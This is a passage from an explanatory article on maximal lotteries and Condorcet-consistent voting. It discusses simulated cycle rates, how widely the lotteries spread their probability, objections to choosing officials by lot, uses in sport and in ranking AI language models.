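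Both cities used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots. It elected Hutchinson and Worlobah, who also have the highest chances under the weighted lottery. Eight voters who ranked Worlobah immediately above Arab could have reversed Worlobah's lead over Arab by swapping the two. Arab would then have been the Condorcet winner, and her chance would have risen from 0.23 to 1. A recount that changed only a few ballots could therefore change the lottery's probabilities by a large amount.

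A Condorcet-consistent rule can also change the result of an election that needs no draw. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that instant-runoff voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner. Two well-known exceptions, in which the Condorcet winner lost, are the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives.

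### What random rankings exaggerate

Simulations produce cycles much more often than real elections do. The simplest model, impartial culture, gives each voter a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates, the chance of a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows. With seven, only about 63% of elections have a Condorcet winner.

Large real electorates differ from impartial culture because their voters have something in common. If 51% of a population prefers a to b, then a wins a vote among 10,000 randomly chosen people about 98% of the time. Under impartial culture, the population is split exactly in half on every pair, so chance decides each contest however many people vote, and the results of different contests need not fit a single ranking.

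Placing voters and candidates in a space does not always remove this problem. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen simulated elections with 100 voters and five candidates at random points on a sphere. Each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest, and only 64.3% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. The points equally far from two candidates divide the sphere into equal halves, so every contest is again an even split on average. Exact ties also occur because the number of voters is even.

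In *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and Seedig (2016) used a spatial model common in political science and found that, with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of elections with three candidates and 59% of those with fifty. Cycles become more common as candidates are added because a Condorcet winner has to beat more opponents. A committee choosing among fifty proposals would therefore need a draw fairly often, even if its members' preferences were well structured.

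### How many candidates share the chances

A draw between two or three candidates may be easier to accept than a draw from the whole field. Brandl and colleagues measured how widely maximal lotteries spread their probability. For each combination of 5, 11 or 21 candidates and 5, 51 or 501 voters, they sampled 100,000 sets of ballots. They used the same model as in their tests of manipulation, which also exaggerates cycles. With 501 voters, they found:

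| Candidates | No draw | Draw among three, unweighted | Draw among three, weighted | Draw among five or more, unweighted | Draw among five or more, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.2% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 39.7% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 37.6% | 47.8% | 31.4% | 21.3% |

With 21 candidates and 501 voters, an average of 3.18 candidates have a chance of winning under the unweighted version and 2.87 under the weighted one. These averages include elections that need no draw. Among elections that do need one, the averages are about 4.2 and 3.7.

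Counting candidates ignores how unequal their chances are. Brandl and colleagues therefore also measured Shannon entropy, which for m candidates is

H(p) = −(the sum of p(x) · log p(x) over all x with p(x) > 0),

with logarithms to base m. It is 0 if one candidate is certain to win and 1 if all m have equal chances. In the earlier five-voter election, the unweighted lottery has an entropy of 1 and the weighted lottery, with chances of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, has an entropy of 0.86. In the 100-voter election where c has a 0.94 chance, the weighted lottery's entropy is only 0.24.

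In the simulations, the unweighted version had considerably higher average entropy than the weighted one, and the gap widened as the number of voters or candidates grew. The weighted version's entropy fell slightly in large electorates. The two versions almost always give a chance to the same candidates, so the weighted version's advantage is mostly in how it divides the chances. Brandl and colleagues found only a handful of cases in millions where the two versions gave chances to entirely different candidates. They found no case in which the unweighted lottery was inefficient by stochastic dominance, although such cases exist.

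The Schwartz rule could in principle draw from many more candidates, since the top cycle of a large random tournament usually contains all of them. But Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, reports that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real-world data. For example, Todd and Volić found a top cycle of three among the eight candidates in the 2022 council election for West Garioch in Aberdeenshire, and those three won the ward's three seats.

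### Should a lottery fill an important office?

Even a rare draw may be unacceptable for a major office. In their paper on consistent probabilistic social choice, Brandl and colleagues write that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as "a failure of deliberative democracy". Rivest and Shen quote a related objection from Roger Myerson. He argues that a random choice depends partly on something unrelated to the voters' preferences, and cites the political scientist William Riker's view that such a result cannot be a pure expression of the voters' will.

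Rivest and Shen reply that Myerson and Riker "have it backwards". They argue that for any deterministic method, there is another method whose winners the voters prefer on average, while no method has this advantage over a maximal lottery. In a cycle, the other method can do this by picking a candidate who beats the deterministic winner, though that candidate loses to somebody else. A maximal lottery has no advantage over a method that always picks one of the candidates the lottery might draw, because the lottery's expected margin against each of them is 0.

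Their own simulations showed little difference between the best methods. They compared a weighted maximal lottery with several deterministic methods in 10,000 simulated elections on the sphere. On average, about 3 more voters in every 100 preferred the lottery's winner to the plurality winner than the reverse, and 1.4 more preferred it to the instant-runoff winner. Against the Schulze method, a deterministic Condorcet-consistent method that compares chains of majority wins, the lottery's advantage was less than 0.01 voters per 100. The Schulze winner was one of the lottery's possible winners 99.5% of the time.

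The fairness argument for a draw is strongest when the ballots are perfectly symmetric. It is weaker in a case like Oakland, where the three majorities had very different margins. The Schulze method, ranked pairs and minimax (which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest) would all have elected Hutchinson there without a draw.

Rivest and Shen also point out that officials already use chance to settle ties. In 2009, two candidates for the council of Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards for a seat, and Wendell, Idaho, chose its mayor by coin toss. In 2010, Sealy, Texas, settled a council election with dice. A cycle is harder to explain to the public than a tie, because a majority prefers another candidate to the winner, however the winner is chosen.

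As a compromise for people who object to lotteries, they propose electing the candidate with the highest probability and breaking ties alphabetically. In their simulations, this variant did better than the lottery against all five other methods they tested, although it loses the guarantee that no method can beat it on average. It would have elected the actual winners in Oakland and Minneapolis.

They recommend the lottery for practical use, but they accept that its reasoning may confuse voters, that officials would need a trustworthy way to make the draw, and that it is unclear how to audit the result efficiently. They also grant that election authorities might reasonably prefer the Schulze method because it is monotonic. The count is easy to organise because each polling station reports only the votes in each pairwise contest (45 contests for ten candidates), and a central office adds them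 up.

Their rule for elections with several maximal lotteries is more doubtful. It picks the lottery with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads the chances as evenly as possible. In the earlier four-voter election where a ties with c, it gives each of them a probability of one half, although c beats nobody. The Schwartz rule makes a certain to win, which seems better.

Political scientists had considered such a lottery for real elections before. In a 1992 article cited in Brandl and colleagues' comparison of maximal lottery schemes, Felsenthal and Machover asked whether Condorcet's procedure should be implemented after two centuries, and discussed the unweighted version. Brandl and colleagues think a draw with equal chances may be easier to carry out and more acceptable to the public, but they object that it ignores even very large majorities. In Oakland, it would give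 Resnick the same chance as Hutchinson, who beat him by 299 votes.

Lotteries are easier to defend when a group makes the same small decision many times. If colleagues choose where to have lunch, and a maximal lottery gives three restaurants chances of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, they will visit them about 150, 50 and 50 times over 250 working days. A person who dislikes risk has less reason to object than in a single election, because bad draws tend to even out. Brandl and colleagues add that software can store the preferences, so nobody has to vote every day, and they suggest internet radio stations as another use. A fresh draw each time is fair in expectation whenever the group stops, unlike taking turns.

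Using the probabilities as shares avoids the draw. This works well for a budget or airtime, but less well for an office. Dividing a four-year term in proportion to the Oakland lottery's probabilities would give Hutchinson about 30 months, Manigo 16 and Resnick just over two.

### Voting tools, sport and the ranking of AI systems

Small groups can use maximal lotteries online. In 2018, Brandl and colleagues listed a French-language website for the unweighted version and a tool called Pnyx for the weighted one. The unweighted version has a following in France, where it is called *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, partly because of two popular videos by Hoang.

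In sport, the ordinary league table is based on the Copeland score, although many leagues count a drawn match as less than half a win. Organisers usually separate teams with equal points by goal difference or a play-off, and draw lots only as a last resort. At the 1990 football World Cup, Ireland and the Netherlands finished their group with identical records, and a draw of lots placed Ireland second. Knockout cups use chance more openly, since a random bracket is a randomised tournament rule. Organisers draw the bracket before the matches, so the title still goes to the team that wins the final. A Schwartz draw after a round robin would lack this advantage, and could give the title to a team several wins behind the leaders.

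*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses maximal lotteries to rank AI systems. It treats each test task as a voter that ranks the systems, which avoids adding up scores on different scales. The method computes a maximal lottery, removes the systems with a positive chance of being drawn, and repeats until every system is ranked. On a benchmark of 25 language models and eight tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner, and each of the next five models was the Condorcet winner among those left. The seventh round gave two models chances of 0.56 and 0.43. In the board game Diplomacy, Copeland scores predicted the results of human games best, ahead of Elo, the rating system used in chess.

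Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that the lottery can shift abruptly with the mix of users. In their example, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. All the margins are equal. If 51% of users are English speakers, model 1 is certain to win. If 49% are, models 1 and 3 each have about a one-half chance of winning.

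They also studied votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The lottery for all users together chose Gemini 2.5 Pro with certainty. For the five most disputed pairs of models, however, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about which was better 42% to 47% of the time. To address this, they propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst expected margin over a range of possible user mixes. It gave four models a positive probability and raised the win rate in the worst-served group, with a modest loss for the best-served group. But it violates population consistency, one of the two axioms that together characterise weighted maximal lotteries.
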